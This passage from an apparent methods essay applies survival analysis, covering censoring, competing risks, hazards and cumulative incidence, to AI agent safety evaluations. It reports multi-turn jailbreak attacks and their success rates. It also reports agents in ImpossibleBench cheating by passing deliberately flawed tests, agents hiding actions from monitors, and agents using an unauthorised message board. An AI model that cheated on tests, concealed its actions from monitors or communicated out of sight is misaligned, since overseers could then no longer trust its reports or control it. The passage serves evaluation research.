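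A small sample can cause this problem by chance. If only four conversations had contained partial answers, a filter that closes each with 75% probability would have closed all four about a third of the time (0.75⁴ = 32%).

Partial adjustment usually helps, but not always. *Is inverse probability of censoring weighting a safer choice than per-protocol analysis* (Xuan et al., 2024) compared weighting with ordinary censoring in simulated trials. Weighting did better in most of them, even when the analysis included the wrong mix of recorded factors. The exception was a case where two biases ran in opposite directions and cancelled out. The same could happen in an agent evaluation if the attacker abandons hopeless conversations and a filter closes promising ones, in which case correcting for only the filter could make the estimate worse.

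### Varying the hazard after a stop

No method can rule out unrecorded causes, so the evaluator should also do a *sensitivity analysis*, which recalculates the result under different assumptions about the stopped runs. Slud and Rubinstein's version uses the ratio of the hazard for stopped runs to the hazard for runs still going. A ratio of 1 gives the Kaplan–Meier estimate.

Suppose that in the hundred-run example the closed conversations would have had twice the usual hazard, or 20% per attempt. The 20% of runs that closed at the first attempt missed two attempts, so 36% of them would have ended in a jailbreak (1 − 0.8²), adding 7.2 points to the net probability. The 14% that closed at the second attempt missed one, adding 2.8 points. The total is 21.9 + 7.2 + 2.8 = 31.9%. Other ratios give:

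| Hazard in closed conversations, compared with open ones | Net probability of a jailbreak within three attempts |
|---|---|
| Zero | 21.9% |
| Half | 24.6% |
| The same | 27.1% |
| Twice | 31.9% |
| 3 times | 36.3% |
| 5 times | 43.9% |
| 10 times | 55.9% |

Assuming a plausible range of ratios gives much narrower limits than Peterson's bounds. In Slud and Rubinstein's data on 167 patients, estimated survival at 51 months is between 26% and 36% for ratios from one half to two, compared with 17% to 43% under Peterson's bounds.

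The data contain no information about the ratio, so the evaluator has to judge what is plausible. *Reference-based sensitivity analysis for time-to-event data* notes that asking experts for a value may be controversial. A *tipping-point analysis* instead finds the ratio at which the study's conclusion would change. For the claim that the net probability is below 30%, the tipping point here is a ratio of about 1.6.

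The weighting example suggests that this claim would be fragile. In that example, the closed conversations would have had a hazard of 39% at the second attempt, 2.8 times the 14% hazard of the open ones. A filter that selects dangerous conversations could easily produce a hazard ratio above 1.6, but a random server fault probably would not.

Oodally, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tipping Point Sensitivity Analysis for Missing Data in Time-to-Event Endpoints*, apply the changed hazard only to subjects whose recorded reason for leaving raises suspicion. An evaluator could similarly raise the hazard for runs that stopped because memory ran out, while leaving it unchanged for runs lost in a power cut. In the version that Oodally and colleagues describe, the analyst:

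1. fits a model of the hazard under independent censoring;
2. multiplies the hazard of the selected subjects after they stopped;
3. simulates the rest of their follow-up, up to the end of the study;
4. repeats the simulation many times and combines the results;
5. increases or decreases the multiplier until the conclusion changes.

A simpler method is to count some of the stopped subjects as failures at the moment they stopped, then count more of them this way until the conclusion changes. Oodally and colleagues warn that methods like this lack theoretical justification and may not give reliable confidence intervals.

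Weighting and sensitivity analysis can also be combined. In *Estimation of the failure time distribution in the presence of informative censoring*, Scharfstein and Robins (2002) adjust for the recorded causes of stopping and then vary the assumed effect of any unrecorded ones.

### Crashes and the cumulative incidence

The cumulative incidence avoids this problem for the closed conversations because it counts them as closures whether or not they were about to end in a jailbreak. If all runs had the same budget, and each ended in a jailbreak, in a closure or by reaching that budget, the cumulative incidence is the share of runs that ended in a jailbreak.

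Crashes reintroduce the problem because a crashed run has no final outcome. The cumulative incidence allows competing events to be related to one another, but it still requires the remaining censoring to be independent of them, given what the analyst has recorded (Plečko, 2026, *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis*).

In the hundred-run example, nine runs crashed with one attempt left. The cumulative incidence would have been 21% if none of them had gone on to a jailbreak and 30% if all of them had. It would have been 21.9% if the hazard in the crashed runs had been the usual 10%, and 23.7% if it had been three times that. If the runs had crashed earlier, the analyst would also have to assume a rate at which the target would have closed those conversations.

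Weighting can correct for related crashes too, but the result may depend on very few runs. Suppose 12 of the 49 runs still going after the second attempt used tools heavily, and all nine crashes were among those 12. The other three would each get a weight of 4. The cumulative incidence would be 24% if one of those three was among the four jailbreaks at the third attempt, and 21% if none was.

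## How agent runs differ from patients

A clinical researcher has to accept whatever ends a patient's follow-up and sees each patient's history only once. An evaluator decides how long a run may last, can often restart it from a saved state, and can run the same task hundreds of times. Evaluators can use this control to learn things that logs don't show, such as how a conversation would have continued if it hadn't been closed. It also creates new sources of error, such as software that replaces every run that crashes.

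### Budgets drawn at random

When a filter decides which runs continue, the analyst has to estimate each run's probability of continuing and may get it wrong. If the evaluator decides by a random draw, the analyst knows that probability exactly.

Davidov and colleagues use such draws to predict how many responses a model will give to a new prompt before the first unsafe one. They want a lower bound for each prompt, set so that for 90% of new prompts the first unsafe response comes no earlier than the bound. An operator could use the bound as a usage limit, or run extra checks on prompts with low bounds. The method has five steps:

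1. Generate many responses to each prompt in a training set, and train a model to predict from a prompt how soon an unsafe response might come.
2. For each prompt in a separate calibration set, use the prediction to choose a target number of responses, up to a cap.
3. Draw at random whether to generate that many responses or none, with a probability fixed before sampling.
4. Weight each drawn prompt by one over its probability, and estimate how often an unsafe response comes before the predicted bound.
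5. Adjust the bounds until the estimated share of misses is at most 10%.

Generating all or nothing is less wasteful than it may look, because when a prompt gets only half its target, the evaluator often can't tell whether the bound held and so learns little from the responses.

Suppose the calibration set has 800 risky prompts with a target of 10 responses each and 200 safer ones with a target of 200 each. Meeting every target would take up to 48,000 responses. With a budget of 18,000, the evaluator can include all the risky prompts and draw each safer one with 25% probability. Suppose an unsafe response comes before the bound for 40 of the risky prompts and for 20 of the 50 safer ones drawn. Each of those 20 has a weight of 4, so the estimated miss rate is (40 + 80)/1,000, or 12%, and the evaluator has to lower the bounds. Without weights, the estimate would be 60/850, or about 7%, and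 the evaluator would wrongly accept the bounds.

Davidov and colleagues choose the probabilities that minimize the average weight within the budget. A prompt that needs four times as many responses as another is therefore drawn half as often, unless the budget is large enough to include it every time.

The test of the method used 99,442 sentences from a public dataset, with the first half of each as a prompt for Llama 3.2 1B, a small model. A classifier labelled about 30 million responses as toxic or not. The bound held for close to 90% of prompts at every budget tested. The prediction model's bounds were too cautious without calibration, and a simpler scheme that ignored the prompt when drawing budgets gave invalid bounds at small budgets.

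The formal guarantee is weaker than these results because it subtracts an allowance from the 90%. The allowance grows with the largest weight and shrinks as the calibration set grows. With 1,000 calibration prompts and a largest weight of 4, the allowance is 33 percentage points at 95% confidence, so the theorem guarantees only 57%. With 20,000 prompts it guarantees about 83%. The guarantee is also an average over all prompts, so an operator can't assume that 90% of the highest bounds hold.

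### Budgets that respond to the run

A budget fixed in advance allots as much effort to a hopeless conversation as to one in which the target has begun to comply. Davidov and colleagues can't shift effort between the two, because their weights depend only on the prompt. If the evaluator dropped half the conversations that began with a flat refusal, the rest would be more promising than usual for their prompts but would be weighted as if they were typical.

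Feldman and Romano, two members of the same team, address budgets that change during multi-turn attacks in *How Many Iterations to Jailbreak?* (2026). In general, a budget can depend on the conversation if the weights do too. Each time, the evaluator decides at random whether to continue, with a probability that depends only on what the log already contains.

Suppose 100 conversations have survived the first turn. The evaluator continues all those with a partial answer and a random third of those with a refusal:

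| Response so far | Conversations | Continued | Weight | Jailbreaks at the next turn | Weighted jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial answer | 40 | 40 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Refusal | 60 | 20 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | | 22 | 26 |

The weighted hazard is 26%, the same as if all 100 conversations had continued with the same success rates. Without weights, it would be 22/60, or 37%. The calculation is the same as for a filter, but here the evaluator set the one-in-three probability, so no unrecorded cause can affect which refusals continue.

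As with a filter, the probability of continuing must never be zero. Very small probabilities are also a problem, because a single jailbreak in a conversation that had a 1% chance of continuing would count as 100 jailbreaks.

A budget can also depend on the results of earlier tasks. In *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026) predict an upper bound on the number of steps an agent will need to complete each task in a stream. Their method, PROBE, raises later bounds after a miss, when a task needs more steps than its bound, and lowers them after a success. It runs each task with a probability based on past results. For skipped tasks, it uses a model's estimate of the chance of a miss. It corrects for this on the tasks it runs, so that the model's errors cancel out on average.

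Maor Lotan and colleagues tested PROBE on coding, document retrieval and instruction following, again with a target of 90%. Uncalibrated predictions were too low too often. A simpler weighted method reached the target but set its bounds higher than necessary. PROBE's bounds were lower, and its results were closer to 90%. These experiments measured time to success, but Lotan and colleagues suggest using the same approach for unsafe behaviour.

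### Continuing a run past its ending

PROBE can also use runs that somebody else stopped. If an employee abandons an agent's task, the company can continue a random sample of such runs in a sandbox and see how they would have ended. The published experiments did not try this, since they started every task from the beginning.

Evaluators can settle some questions that the log leaves open by continuing stopped runs. In the earlier example of an attack, 50 of 100 conversations closed after the first attempt, and 10 of the other 50 ended in a jailbreak at the second. That log was compatible with net probabilities of 10%, 20% and 50%. Suppose a separate filter closed the conversations, and the evaluator restores 20 of them at random with the filter off. If 16 end in a jailbreak at the second attempt, we can estimate that 40 of all 50 closed conversations would have done so, which gives a net probability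 of 50%. Even with only 20 continued conversations, the 95% confidence interval for the share of closed conversations that would end in a jailbreak is 56% to 94%. This puts the net probability between about 38% and 57%, so independent censoring, which gave 20%, is no longer plausible.

To find out how the conversations closed by the filter would have continued, the evaluator needs to resume them from their saved state. The filter closed them because of how they had developed, and a conversation restarted from the beginning might develop differently. The saved state of a chat may be just the transcript, but an agent's includes files, databases and running programs. Some of an agent's actions, such as sending an email, also cannot be undone.

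A crash or an outside filter can leave no trace in the transcript, so the agent continues as if nothing had happened. If the agent itself decided to stop, restoring the run after that decision would probably just lead it to stop again. The evaluator has to change something, and each change answers a different question:

| What the evaluator does | What the continued run shows |
|---|---|
| Tells the agent to keep going | How often it fails when a user pushes it to continue |
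| Removes the command for giving up | How often it fails when it has no way out |
| Returns to just before the decision and lets the agent choose again | How often it fails when it chooses to continue from that point |

The third option, restoring the agent's state and running it again, has no counterpart in medicine. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so an agent in the same state may give up in one run and continue in another. If it gives up in six of ten repeats, the other four show what happens when it continues. Because only chance separates the two groups, giving up at that state is independent of later failure, provided that the evaluator has restored everything that affects the agent.

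But if the agent gives up in all ten repeats, the evaluator can observe what happens after that point only by pressing it to continue or removing its option to stop. Those four continued runs also don't show what an agent that had decided to stop would do if it had to continue. And if the agent has finished its task, the evaluator can extend the run only by adding work, which makes it a different task.

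### Retries that inflate the failure rate

Evaluation software often restarts a crashed run from the beginning and reports only the run that finished. This raises the measured failure rate even if the crashes are random.

Suppose that at each of up to ten attempts an agent has a 5% hazard of failure and a 10% hazard of crashing. Without crashes, 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, of runs would end in a failure. With crashes, the outcomes of each run started are:

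- failure: (0.05/0.15)(1 − 0.85¹⁰) = 26.8%;
- all ten attempts without a failure: 0.85¹⁰ = 19.7%;
- crash: 53.5%.

If the software replaces every crashed run until one finishes, the reported failure rate is 26.8/(26.8 + 19.7), or 58%. Replacement removes a larger share of the safe runs, because a run has to avoid a crash ten times to survive all ten attempts, while a run that fails at the first attempt has little time to crash. Dropping crashed runs has the same effect, but replacement makes it harder to notice because the results contain the full number of runs.

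The error grows with the crash rate:

| Hazard of a crash per attempt | Reported failure rate | Runs started per reported result |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 1.0 |
| 1% | 42% | 1.1 |
| 5% | 48% | 1.5 |
| 10% | 58% | 2.2 |
| 20% | 77% | 4.1 |

Retries also distort the measured timing of failures. If the true hazard of failure is 5% at every attempt and the crash hazard is 10%, the hazard of failure among the reported runs is 10.8% at the first attempt, 8.6% at the fifth and 5.6% at the tenth. An analyst would wrongly conclude that the agent becomes safer as it goes on.

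The remedy is to keep every run that started and censor the crashed ones at the crash. For 100 reported results, the evaluator would have started about 215 runs, with about 58 failures in 1,150 attempts. That gives a hazard of 5% per attempt and the correct 40% probability of failure over ten attempts. Resuming a crashed run from its last saved state, or repeating only the request that the server rejected, also avoids the problem because neither discards attempts that the agent survived.

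### Why a falling hazard may come from the tasks

A hazard can also appear to fall because tasks differ in difficulty. The debate over Ord's half-life proposal is about this effect, and "failure" there means not completing the task. The data came from METR, a research organisation that had tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software.

Ord recognised the problem in a footnote to the original essay, *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, and gave a similar explanation for the human results. People succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, their success rate at 12 hours would be about 6%, but it was above 20%. People may recover from mistakes, or the data may just have combined people of different ability.

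Later analysts fitted a Weibull curve, whose shape parameter k is below 1 if the hazard falls over time, 1 if it is constant, and above 1 if it rises. According to Zhao, Hamilton (2026) found a k of about 0.37 for humans and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. Ord's later view that the hazard falls is based on fits like these.

Zhao shows that such a fit sets only a lower limit on the shape within each task. A fitted shape of 0.6 is compatible with a true shape of 0.6, 1 or 2, depending on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. In one simulation with a constant hazard within every task, the fitted shape was 0.53.

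Running each task more than once can show whether an agent has the same chance of success on every task or always passes some and always fails others. Suppose an agent succeeds in half of its runs on one-hour tasks. If it has a 50% chance on every task, it will succeed twice in a row on 25% of them. If half the tasks are trivial for it and half are impossible, it will succeed twice in a row on 50%. One run per task can't distinguish these cases, because the success rate is 50% in both.

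Zhao turns this into a test of the hazard. Let H(t) be the hazard that accumulates over a task of length t, and let Z be the difficulty of a particular task. In Zhao's model, the probability of success is exp(−Z·H(t)), so the probability that two independent runs both succeed is

exp(−Z·H(t)) × exp(−Z·H(t)) = exp(−Z·2H(t)).

An agent is as likely to complete two runs of one task without failing as it is to complete one run of an equally difficult task that is long enough to accumulate twice the hazard. That longer task is twice as long if the hazard is constant, less than twice as long if the hazard rises during the run, and more than twice as long if it falls. Under a Weibull model with shape parameter k, it is 2^(1/k) times as long.

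Here is what this means for one of Zhao's curves, at the task length where the agent succeeds half the time:

| Hazard within each task | One run succeeds | Two runs both succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Falling (k = 0.8) | 50% | 33% |
| Constant (k = 1) | 50% | 36% |
| Rising (k = 2) | 50% | 43% |

Repeated runs in METR's data suggest a rising hazard. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría (2026), which found that the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the length at which a single run does. A constant hazard would make it four times shorter. In Zhao's model, the observed ratios correspond to a shape parameter of about 1.6.

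### The same steps in a longer task

That conclusion also requires assuming that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Otherwise, comparing short and long tasks doesn't show what happens within either. Zhao proves that final results alone, however many there are, usually can't reveal whether this assumption is wrong.

Zhao therefore tested it directly, with chains of simple arithmetic in which each step used the previous result and two numbers from lists in the prompt. A 24-step task was exactly the first 24 steps of a 48-step task, so the same steps could be scored in both. Each experiment used 100 new chains and ran each one eight times at each length. The last column shows how much more often the model got the shared steps right in the shorter task:

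| Experiment | Model | Shared steps | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 | 15.5 (10.7 to 20.1) |
| Replication, same settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 | 14.0 (9.8 to 18.4) |
| Replication, recommended settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 | 12.8 (8.3 to 17.6) |
| Search for the cause | Qwen3-8B | 24 | 9.5 (5.1 to 14.1) |
| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | 48 | 31.5 (26.0 to 36.7) |

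In the pilot, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right when the task ended there, compared with 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. With the recommended settings, the difference came mostly at the end of those 24 steps. Among runs still correct after step 18, 1.8% failed over the next six steps when the task ended at step 24, compared with 13.4% when it continued.

The longer lists in the prompt seem to be the main cause. For Qwen3-8B, they added 11.5 points, asking for more answers added 1.3, and a change in the instructions subtracted 3.3, for a total difference of 9.5 points. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists explained about half of the difference.

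The experiments also tested whether the hazard changed within the longer task alone. If the hazard is constant, the probability of getting 48 steps right is the square of the probability of getting 24 right. If the hazard falls, the 48-step probability is higher than that square. In the pilot it was lower by an average of 49.5 percentage points, so the hazard rose during the run. The equivalent gap for gpt-oss-20b over 96 steps was 13.2 points.

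The results show that a task's early steps can be harder because the task is long, which casts doubt on a hazard inferred from tasks of different lengths. METR's tasks may not behave the same way, since these were two fairly small models doing artificial arithmetic.

Evaluators who record the attempt at which each run fails don't need that inference, but they still have to allow for differences between tasks. For example, Topol found that the hazard for Phi-3 Mini fell over ten tries. To check whether differences between the 60 prompts explain the decline, an evaluator could repeat the ten tries many times on each prompt and compare the hazard on early and late tries. If the two are equal for each prompt, the overall decline comes from the mix of prompts.

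### Agents that know their budget

A patient usually doesn't know when a study will end, and knowing wouldn't change the course of most diseases. But an agent may read in its instructions that it has ten attempts, and act differently on the last one.

According to Bouke, comparing evaluations with different budgets then requires a model of how the agent's behaviour changes with the attempts remaining.

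Suppose an agent has a 1% hazard of an out-of-scope action at every attempt except the last one allowed, when it becomes desperate and the hazard is 10%. An evaluator who tests it with ten attempts and correctly finds an incidence of 17.8% would be wrong about other budgets:

| Budget | Prediction from the ten-attempt test | True incidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9%, read off the curve at attempt 5 | 13.5% |
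| 10 | 17.8%, observed | 17.8% |
| 20 | 32.4%, assuming the second ten attempts are like the first | 25.6% |

The prediction for five attempts is too low because it leaves out the last-attempt risk, and the prediction for 20 is too high because it counts that risk twice. An evaluator can check for such effects by assigning different budgets at random and not telling some agents their budget. If running every agent for 20 attempts is too expensive, the evaluator can tell them all that they have 20 attempts and stop a random half after ten without warning. This gives the hazards for the first ten attempts of a 20-attempt run, but it can't show what happens near the end.

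Extrapolation can work better when the target has no budget to observe. For best-of-N attacks, which try many variations of one request, *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that measurements from a few tries accurately predict the risk from many. The prediction must still account for differences between requests. Suppose the average success rate on the first try is 10%. If every request has that same rate, nearly all will succeed within 50 tries. If one request in ten always succeeds and the rest never do, the success rate will still be 10% after 50 tries. Trying each request several times shows which case is closer.

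An agent may also know that a monitor is watching and hide what it does. In Bouke's model, the effect depends on whether the monitor halts runs. If it does, concealment lowers the hazard of a halt, which gives the agent more attempts at which to fail. If the monitor only records, concealment keeps failures out of the log, so the estimated hazard of failure is too low.

### Runs that affect one another

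Many agent runs share a server, an environment or a provider, so one outage can end dozens at once. If an evaluator runs all the hacking tasks in the morning and all the fraud tasks in the afternoon, an afternoon outage censors only the fraud runs. Zhao avoided this kind of problem by shuffling the runs of both lengths and submitting them together. The runs still shared a cache on the server, and Zhao treats their independence as plausible but not guaranteed.

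Dependence matters most for estimates of whether any agent in a group will fail. Suppose five agents have ten attempts each. At every attempt, each agent has a 1% hazard of an out-of-scope action and a 5% chance of finishing or stopping safely. The cumulative incidence for one agent is 7.7%. For the group, it depends on how the runs are related:

| Relation between the five runs | Probability that at least one agent fails |
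|---|---|
| All fail together or not at all | 7.7% |
| Independent | 33.0% |
| No two ever fail together | 38.4% |

The incidence of failure would be only 15.9% for one agent with 50 attempts, lower than for a group of five agents with ten attempts each. The single agent will probably finish or stop safely long before its 50th attempt, whereas each of the five gets its own chance to fail. According to Bouke, the two setups are equivalent in general only if all attempts are interchangeable, the hazards are identical, and the whole group stops as soon as any one agent's run ends.

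Communication between agents changes the hazards. In the OpenAI incident, agents discussed tasks on an unauthorised message board. An agent that learns about a security hole from another agent may be more likely to break in, while one that learns a task is impossible may give up sooner. Bouke therefore treats the idea that sharing acts like a larger budget as a hypothesis to test. The evaluator would give communicating groups and groups of isolated agents the same total number of attempts, then check whether the communicating groups fail more often.

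## Comparing models, attacks and safeguards

The model in the hundred-run example has a 10% hazard of a jailbreak at each attempt and a 20% hazard of closing the conversation. Call it model A. Suppose model B has the same jailbreak hazard but a 50% hazard of closing the conversation. With up to three attempts per conversation and no crashes, they compare as follows:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
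| Hazard of a jailbreak at each attempt | 10% | 10% |
| Hazard of a closure at each attempt | 20% | 50% |
| Conversations that end in a jailbreak | 21.9% | 15.6% |
| Conversations that the model closes | 43.8% | 78.0% |
| Conversations still open after three attempts | 34.3% | 6.4% |
| Net probability of a jailbreak, without closures | 27.1% | 27.1% |

Model B has a lower jailbreak rate per conversation than model A only because its conversations are shorter. Each attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding against either model, but a conversation lasts 2.19 attempts on average with model A and 1.56 with model B, so about 22% of conversations with model A end in a jailbreak, compared with 16% for model B.

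If users can restart, the comparison depends on what limits them. The figures below assume that attempts work equally well in a new conversation:

| Limit on the attacker | Success against A | Success against B |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation of up to three attempts | 22% | 16% |
| Ten such conversations | 92% | 82% |
| 20 attempts, in as many conversations as needed | 88% | 88% |
| Account suspended at the first closure | 33% | 17% |

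An attacker who can restart freely needs ten attempts on average against either model. Model B closes conversations sooner, but this only means that the attacker has to open more of them, about 6.4 instead of 4.6. If the attacker also loses the account when a conversation is closed, model B is twice as safe.

*A Guide to Estimating Conditional Average Treatment Effects in Competing Risks Settings* (Klippert, Friedrich and Pauly, 2026) describes the medical version of this problem. A cancer treatment that causes more deaths from heart disease leads to fewer deaths from cancer, even if it does nothing against the cancer. A closed conversation is a far better outcome than a fatal heart attack, so model B's tradeoff may be worthwhile. But a model that closes so many conversations with attackers may also close many with ordinary users, so the evaluator should test it on harmless requests too.

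### Comparing hazards

Suppose an evaluator runs the attack 1,000 times against each model and gets exactly the expected results:

| Attempt | Open runs, A | Jailbreaks, A | Open runs, B | Jailbreaks, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 2 | 700 | 70 | 400 | 40 |
| 3 | 490 | 49 | 160 | 16 |

The *log-rank test* compares hazards. For each attempt, it divides the total number of jailbreaks between the models in proportion to their open runs, then compares each model's actual count with this expected count. At attempt 2, there were 110 jailbreaks among 1,100 open runs. Model A had 700 of those runs, so its expected count was 70, the same as its actual count. The counts also match at the other attempts, so the test finds no difference. Applied to closures, the test finds a large difference, because model A closed 438 conversations and its expected count was about 700.

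*Cause-specific regression* also compares hazards, but it can adjust for other differences between runs, such as the kind of task. When time is measured in attempts, the analyst can fit it as an ordinary logistic regression on a table with one row per attempt. Here that means 2,190 rows for model A and 1,560 for model B. The outcome is 1 if the attempt produced a jailbreak and 0 if it didn't, including when the model closed the conversation. The regression is

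log[p/(1 − p)] = α_t + βx,

where p is the hazard of a jailbreak, α_t is a constant for each attempt number, and x is 0 for model A and 1 for model B. The ratio of the odds for the two models is exp(β). In this example β is zero, so the ratio is 1.

A second regression, with closures as the outcome, gives an odds ratio of 4, because the odds of a closure are 0.5/0.5 for model B and 0.2/0.8 for model A. The hazard of a closure is 2.5 times as high for model B as for model A. Odds ratios exaggerate differences when hazards are large, so reporting the regression's predicted hazards is clearer.

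Analysts sometimes fit all the endings together in a multinomial regression, which compares each ending with continuing. Here, the jailbreak coefficient would make model B look easier to jailbreak than model A only because fewer of model B's conversations continue. The odds of a jailbreak against continuing are 0.1/0.7 for model A and 0.1/0.4 for model B, so model B's odds are 1.75 times as high.

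### Comparing cumulative incidences

*Gray's test* (1988) compares cumulative incidences. In the example, it would find a clear difference between 219 and 156 jailbreaks. If the runs are independent, chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in a thousand comparisons. When all runs have the same budget and none crashes, simply comparing the two percentages gives nearly the same result.

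*Fine–Gray regression*, from 1999, is the version that can adjust for other differences. It models the subdistribution hazard, which keeps closed conversations in the denominator:

| Attempt | Model A | Model B | Ratio of B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100/1,000 = 10.0% | 100/1,000 = 10.0% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 70/900 = 7.8% | 40/900 = 4.4% | 0.57 |
| 3 | 49/830 = 5.9% | 16/860 = 1.9% | 0.32 |

At attempt 3, 700 of the 860 runs in model B's denominator are closed conversations. Keeping them in the denominator links the regression directly to the cumulative incidence, because a model with a lower subdistribution hazard at every attempt always has a lower cumulative incidence.

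The regression assumes that the ratio is the same at every attempt, and here it would estimate a single value of about 0.7. This is reasonable evidence that fewer of model B's conversations end in a jailbreak. But the true ratio of the hazards per attempt in an open conversation is 1, so the estimate does not mean that each such attempt is 30% less likely to work against model B.

When the ratio changes over time, as it does here, the single estimate can also depend on how long the runs lasted and when they were censored. Nabi, Tian and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Average Cause-Specific Hazard* and add that a ratio doesn't show the absolute risk in either group. They propose dividing the cumulative incidence by the average time a run lasts, up to the horizon. For the two models this gives 0.219/2.19 and 0.156/1.56, or 10% per attempt for both.

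When the hazard of failure changes between attempts, the number of failures divided by the number of attempts depends on how many runs end early for other reasons. When the hazard is constant, it doesn't. Suppose the hazard is 20% at the first attempt and 5% at the second, and nothing else ends a run. Then 100 runs produce 24 failures in 180 attempts, a rate of 13.3%. If a server fault stops half of the surviving runs after the first attempt, there are 22 failures in 140 attempts, a rate of 15.7%, so the same model looks worse. The measure Nabi and colleagues propose is 13.3% in both cases, provided the fault was unrelated to failure.

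No single number covers everything an evaluator may want to know. Suppose model C has a jailbreak hazard of 8% and closes only 2% of open conversations at each attempt. It resists each attempt better than model B, but 21.7% of its conversations end in a jailbreak, compared with 15.6% for model B. Latouche and colleagues recommended in 2013 that researchers report both the hazards and the cumulative incidences for every kind of ending. The first four rows of the opening table give these figures for models A and B.

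### Total and direct effects

Young and colleagues distinguish two causal effects. The *total effect* is the difference in cumulative incidence with competing events left in place, and the *direct effect* is the difference in net probability with competing events removed. Replacing model A with model B has a total effect of −6.3 percentage points and a direct effect of zero.

The total effect is easier to estimate than the direct effect. If the evaluator uses the same tasks for both models and no run crashes, the total effect is the difference between the two jailbreak rates. Estimating the direct effect also requires independent censoring of the closed conversations. Assigning tasks to models at random doesn't guarantee this, because the closures themselves aren't randomized. If model A closes conversations at random but model B closes the ones most likely to end in a jailbreak, the net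 probability for model B is above 27.1%, and model B is the easier model to jailbreak once closures are removed.

Differences in hazards generally don't measure causal effects, even in a randomised experiment without competing events. Suppose each attempt at an attack has a 50% chance of success on 100 easy tasks and no chance on 100 hard ones. A safeguard blocks every jailbreak at the first attempt and does nothing afterwards. Without it, 50 easy and 100 hard tasks remain at the second attempt, and the hazard is 25/150, or 17%. With it, all 200 tasks remain, and the hazard is 50/200, or 25%. The safeguard seems to make the second attempt more dangerous, although it does nothing at that point. The cumulative incidence over both attempts correctly shows the benefit, because the safeguard lowers it from 37.5% to 25%.

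The direct effect also describes a model that can never close a conversation, which may be of little practical interest. Stensrud, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Separable Effects for Causal Inference in the Presence of Competing Events*, propose splitting the treatment into one component that acts on the failure and another that acts on the competing event. Suppose model D has a jailbreak hazard of 5% and closes half of the open conversations at each attempt, so 8.3% of its conversations end in a jailbreak. A hybrid with model D's answers and model A's closures would have a jailbreak rate of 11.6%. Better answers then account for 10.3 points of the 13.6-point improvement from A to D, and more closures account for the other 3.3.

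The split between closures and answers depends on the order of the calculation. Starting with a hybrid of model D's closures and model A's answers gives a rate of 15.6%, so closures account for 6.3 points and answers for 7.3. Analysts have to state which hybrid they used.

An evaluator can often build the hybrid, for example by attaching one product's filter to another product's model. In medicine it is usually hypothetical, because one pill produces all of a drug's effects. The two parts can fairly be called *direct* and *indirect* only if neither component affects something that influences both kinds of ending, a condition given in *Generalized interpretation and identification of separable effects in competing event settings* (2020). A filter that issued warnings before closing a conversation could break this condition, because the warnings might change how the attacker writes.

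### What the flag changed in ImpossibleBench

*Estimation of separable direct and indirect effects in continuous time* (2020) describes two scientists who know how a treatment changes the incidence of both kidney events and deaths but still disagree about how it affects the kidneys. The flagging result from ImpossibleBench is open to even more disagreement because only one of the two incidences is known.

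*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) took 349 real software bugs and altered the tests that check each fix. It copied one check and gave the copy a different expected result, so no honest fix could pass both. Agents had instructions to stop if they found a flawed test, but the software kept the run going, with feedback after each of up to ten submissions. In a second condition, agents could submit a set phrase to flag the task for a human, which ended the run at once. With this option, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and that of OpenAI's o3 from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

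The total effect for GPT-5 is therefore −45 points. If each task was run once, the margin of error is about 6 points either way, so chance can't explain it. But the flag was both a way out and a new instruction, which may have made the agent less inclined to cheat. The 45 runs in every 100 that no longer cheated could fit any of these descriptions:

| Explanation | What these runs do when a flag ends the run | What they would do if a flag did not end the run |
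|---|---|---|
| The agent stops before it would have cheated | Flag the task | Cheat later |
| The agent is less inclined to cheat, and flags | Flag the task | Keep submitting honest code |
| The agent is less inclined to cheat, and does not flag | Submit honest code that fails | Keep submitting honest code |

Counting the flags would separate the last explanation from the other two. Separating the first two requires a third condition in which agents get the same instruction, but the software acknowledges a flag and lets the run continue. If GPT-5 cheated in 40% of those runs, for example, the instruction would account for 14 of the 45 points and ending the run for the other 31. This estimate would still be imperfect, because the agent would learn after its first flag that the run continues, which could change its behaviour.

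The log should also record when each run cheated or flagged the task, and counting submissions is probably too coarse a way to time this. Averaged over all models tested, the cheating rate was 33% with one submission and 38% with several, so most agents that cheat seem to do so by their first submission, after many tool calls. A log of tool calls could show, for example, whether an agent edited a test file before it considered flagging the task.

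A flag could also lead agents to abandon tasks they could have solved. Zhong and colleagues checked this on the original, solvable tasks and found a relatively small loss in performance.

### Attack rankings that change with the budget

Comparisons between attacks have the same problem as comparisons between models, because an attack that restarts often or makes more attempts has more chances to succeed. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, tested five multi-turn attacks on 159 harmful requests. With the large budget, each attack kept its original settings and could exchange up to 50 messages with the target. With the small one, each had ten exchanges, at most three retries per turn and no restarts. They also compared each attack's own judge with a stricter rule that required three judges to agree. These are the success rates against GPT-4o:

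| Attack | Large budget, own judge | Small budget, own judge | Large budget, three judges | Small budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| XTeaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |

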